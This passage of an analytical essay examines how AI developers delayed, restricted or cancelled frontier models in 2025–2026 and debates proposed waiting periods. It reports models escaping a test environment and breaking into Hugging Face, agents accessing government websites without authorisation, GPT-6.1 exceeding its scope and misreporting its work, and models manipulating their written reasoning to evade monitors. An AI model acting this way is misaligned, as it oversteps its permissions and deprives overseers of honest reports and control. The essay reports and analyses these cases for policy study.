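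Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in sensitive fields, in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors at this level of capability can make such a case. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

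A developer loses least by waiting in these situations. One with a long lead is unlikely to be overtaken, as in the 2% case, and one whose rivals are all careful has less reason to fear that they will rush. Anthropic makes no promise to delay when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless, which is when the pressure to release is greatest.

Anthropic argued that pausing alone in that situation could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act,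 and that a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to implement.

The argument about a careless rival is serious, but almost any developer could use it, since each tends to consider itself more responsible than the others. It also holds only if Anthropic does more good by staying at the front than harm by adding to the race.

The old pledge was less firm than many people believed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that it already had an escape clause. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but from 2024 it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund think Anthropic would probably never have paused. They also think the old policy created a perverse incentive,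 because a company that must pause when it declares a model dangerous has a reason not to declare it dangerous.

Their first reaction to the revision was negative, but they came to think that honesty about the constraints was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They still see the loss of the pledge as a real drawback, because releasing a dangerous model in breach of it would have brought public scrutiny, and a pause would have been a credible warning to governments. In Imbrie, Daniels and Toner's terms, Anthropic had tied its hands, if loosely, and has now untied them for the hardest case. However, Anthropic (2026) stated explicitly in an April update that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit.

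### OpenAI's open-weight model

OpenAI did postpone one release for safety reasons in this period. The release was an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. OpenAI first planned to release it in June 2025 but delayed it for what Altman called "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). In July, a week before the planned launch, Altman postponed it again for "additional safety tests" and a review of high-risk areas, according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. OpenAI released the model, called gpt-oss, on 5 August 2025.

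The second postponement, which lasted about three weeks, is a clearer case of release delay than GPT-4 because OpenAI had announced a date and then publicly moved it. Safety testing mattered more than usual, since a company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Aidan Clark, who led the research, wrote, "This one can't be deprecated," in a post quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Waiting probably lost OpenAI little revenue, because it could keep selling ChatGPT and its other models.

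OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss included the fine-tuning that the Financial Times had found missing from the company's tests of its newer models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers, acting as attackers, retrained a near-final version to stop refusing dangerous requests. They did this to see whether such training could bring the model to High capability in biology or cybersecurity.

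OpenAI also asked METR, the successor to ARC's evaluation team, to review these methods. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI had asked only for changes it could carry out within 14 business days.

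## Models held back in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both withheld models they could have sold. Both companies had close rivals by then, so waiting was riskier than it had been for OpenAI in 2022.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Because this skill helps criminals break into software as well as helping defenders repair it, Anthropic released the model only to selected users.

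Anthropic kept the model from the public while selling it to some large customers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Google, a competitor in AI, among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and charged $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

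Anthropic also published a 244-page system card. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it was the company's first for a model that it was not putting on general sale. Anthropic announced no plan for a commercial release.

The public waited about two months. Anthropic introduced two successors on 9 June, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had not designed to be "safe for general use", went only to selected partners at first. The safeguards let Anthropic sell the model's other abilities while restricting the dangerous ones.

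Anthropic said that its own teams, the US and UK governments and private organisations together spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before launch. The outside experts who tested GPT-4 had spent at most about 2,000 hours on the whole model. The wait for Fable was much shorter than for GPT-4, but the testing was probably no lighter.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model meets this threshold if it can, without human help, find zero-day flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

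OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. Following its framework, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

An accident in July had already slowed the company's research. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August.

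OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring its models took about 20% as much computing power as running them.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, but judged its safeguards good enough for release. It began releasing the model within days, about four weeks after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes these safeguards:

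- OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. It refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.
- OpenAI trained it to respect security restrictions. In tests modelled on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure 56% of the time, while Astra never did.
- Automated monitors read the model's reasoning and actions, and stop work that looks unauthorised.
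- Only a small group of testers received Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at first. OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

These were large improvements, but the refusal figure means that about one jailbreak request in twelve still got past the model's own training, leaving the other safeguards to catch it. The monitoring also had a weakness. Days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company's ability to rely on a model's written reasoning was "progressively diminishing", Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Advanced models, including Astra, can manipulate that reasoning, and some can finish complex tasks without writing out their reasoning at all.

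Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing progress on one of its own models because of cyber concerns. That narrow claim may well be right. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview for similar reasons, but had not announced that it was slowing the model's development.

OpenAI had cited safety as a reason for holding back models before 2026. It withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, and it said it had delayed GPT-4 for safety reasons, although it is disputed how much of the time before GPT-4's release was a real delay. In 2025 it postponed its open-weight model for extra tests.

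OpenAI handled Astra differently by interrupting training and research. This is a greater sacrifice than delaying a release, because it can set back later models too. But OpenAI had not published a launch date for Astra, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the four weeks the company would have needed anyway.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. This was its clearest decision not to release a model. The Wall Street Journal first reported the story, and Kanchwala (2026) summarises its report in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users. It also sometimes went beyond its task without asking permission.

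Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks. Persistence makes an agent more useful on long jobs, but may also make it more likely to work around a restriction. Only four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, so evidently not all of the alignment gains carried over to the next version.

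The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models on tasks involving external tools. It had just disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. OpenAI said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The pause therefore depended on safeguards rather than a fixed date, but OpenAI alone would judge when they were sufficient.

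OpenAI's customers lost little from the cancellation. They still had GPT-6 Astra, and the company had launched two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, roughly two to six weeks after GPT-6.1 would have come out. Cancelling a model amounts to a short delay when a company releases them this often.

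Outside experts welcomed the decision but wanted someone other than OpenAI to check it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight and warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared may not fix the underlying cause. That concern may also apply to GPT-6.2.

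Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it strange that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he added that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought that slowing down was beside the point and that governments should set enforceable rules.

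GPT-6.1 is still better evidence of restraint than GPT-4. OpenAI had chosen a launch month for GPT-6.1 and the model was nearly ready, but the company changed its plans because of bad test results. With GPT-4, OpenAI never named a result that would have stopped the release.

### The US government's part

Before OpenAI delayed Astra, the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to them for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the company disabled both models for every customer. According to VPN Central, Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

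Anthropic had already released the models with what it considered strong safeguards, and it opposed the order. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that the concern was a technique for jailbreaking Fable 5. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

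The government then turned to OpenAI. The Information reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Altman told staff GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the government had requested it. In a memo, he wrote that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. He reportedly thought agreeing was the quickest way to a wide release. OpenAI may have been free to refuse, but what had just happened to Anthropic probably made refusing look risky.

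OpenAI seems to have initiated the delay of Astra itself. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". At the time, officials were developing a voluntary process for reviewing models before release, and had briefed some companies that week. The companies still did not know how long a review would take or what the government hoped to learn from it.

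The prospect of government intervention probably made it easier for OpenAI to delay GPT-6 Astra and cancel GPT-6.1, though none of this shows that the government demanded either decision. A developer gains less by rushing out a risky model if officials might delay it or force its withdrawal. OpenAI also confirmed the cancellation the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when launching a model with known faults would have looked especially bad.

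Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview looks the most voluntary of the three, since it came before the government's interventions in June. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was also following its own framework. It could have changed that framework, and was rewriting it in August, but ignoring a published rule would have been embarrassing.

### Commercial and reputational motives

A limited release can be good business. Anthropic still had paying users for Mythos Preview. A warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises it to companies that want to defend themselves. On the day OpenAI explained Astra's restrictions, Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue.

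Reddit users debated whether the alarm about Mythos was marketing, and some recalled GPT-2 (InfoQ, 2026). One commenter suspected that the model was too expensive to be much use except as marketing. After Anthropic called in June for a global pause in AI development, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine.

The danger was real, though. Astra found two previously unknown flaws during one of OpenAI's tests and used them in an attack, and a government with no interest in promoting Anthropic considered its models dangerous enough to suspend them. The restrictions also hindered defenders. OpenAI acknowledged that they would block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

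OpenAI also had to think about keeping its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. Several of the company's safety leaders had already gone, including Johannes Heidecke, who had defended its faster testing in 2025. Freedman still considered the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models.

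OpenAI paused training while its closest rival, Anthropic, did not, which is the best evidence that OpenAI accepted a real competitive disadvantage. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that, days before OpenAI described its training pause in August, Anthropic had said its own safeguards, if followed, made a pause unnecessary. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member who co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign. She argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether or not anyone compels them.

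On 30 November, shortly after Anthropic's stock market debut, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January or later, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models (those among the most capable in existence) until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse.

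Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its allies.

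One morning's share price is little evidence of why investors bought, and they may have been reacting to something else. But if investors reward a pause, it costs the company less, so it is weaker evidence of the company's commitment to safety. This could still be good for safety, because other companies would have a selfish reason to pause too.

### Proposals for a shared waiting period

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* had called on the industry to slow down. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. In November, Amodei outlined a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require testing and place outside evaluators inside the companies. It would also block the training or release of models that reached certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety.

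The most unusual part is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. The wait would give people time to find a model's faults before it influenced its successor.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself, during which it will not use a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security staff can use it. Parekh notes that Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. The period may be 14 days rather than 60 to 90 because a company is less willing to wait when its rivals don't have to.

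A developer loses less by waiting if a common rule makes its rivals wait too. Suppose one developer finishes a model on 1 January and its rival finishes an equally good one on 1 March. If only the leader waits 60 days before using its model for research, it starts on 2 March and has lost its lead. If both wait, the leader starts on 2 March and the rival on 30 April, so the leader keeps its lead.

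The same reasoning applies to releases. In the earlier invented example, a rule that also held back a close rival could reduce the cost of a month's delay from $110 million towards $14 million. Amodei's waiting period should cost even less, because it restricts only research use and a developer could keep selling the model.

A 90-day wait works only if it covers the important rivals. Amodei thinks US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If the wait delayed each new generation of US models by the full 90 days, and Chinese developers did not wait, a six-month lead would disappear after two generations. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models in the meantime. Amodei does not propose stopping altogether, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He wants the US to seek coordination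 with China while keeping its export controls.

Some politicians see no need for a law. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, told the companies in September to slow down without asking for anything in return, and preferred to discipline them through product liability, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also said safety was the companies' responsibility. Both companies had shown that they can slow down without permission. But a company that does so alone puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, and a private agreement among rivals to slow down together could raise antitrust problems.

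Another objection is that such rules favour incumbents. Karpf observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. In October Sacks attacked a safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill classed any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. Terry reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) that Amodei's November proposals were also received coolly outside Anthropic.

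Sacks has a point about fixed thresholds, because as computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will pass them with models that are no longer near the frontier. Amodei's outline covers only companies at or near the frontier, which avoids much of this problem if the law's definition keeps up with the technology. Audits and embedded evaluators would still be easier for a large company to afford. The waiting period wouldn't affect most start-ups, but one that caught up with Anthropic would have to start waiting just when it had a chance to pull ahead.
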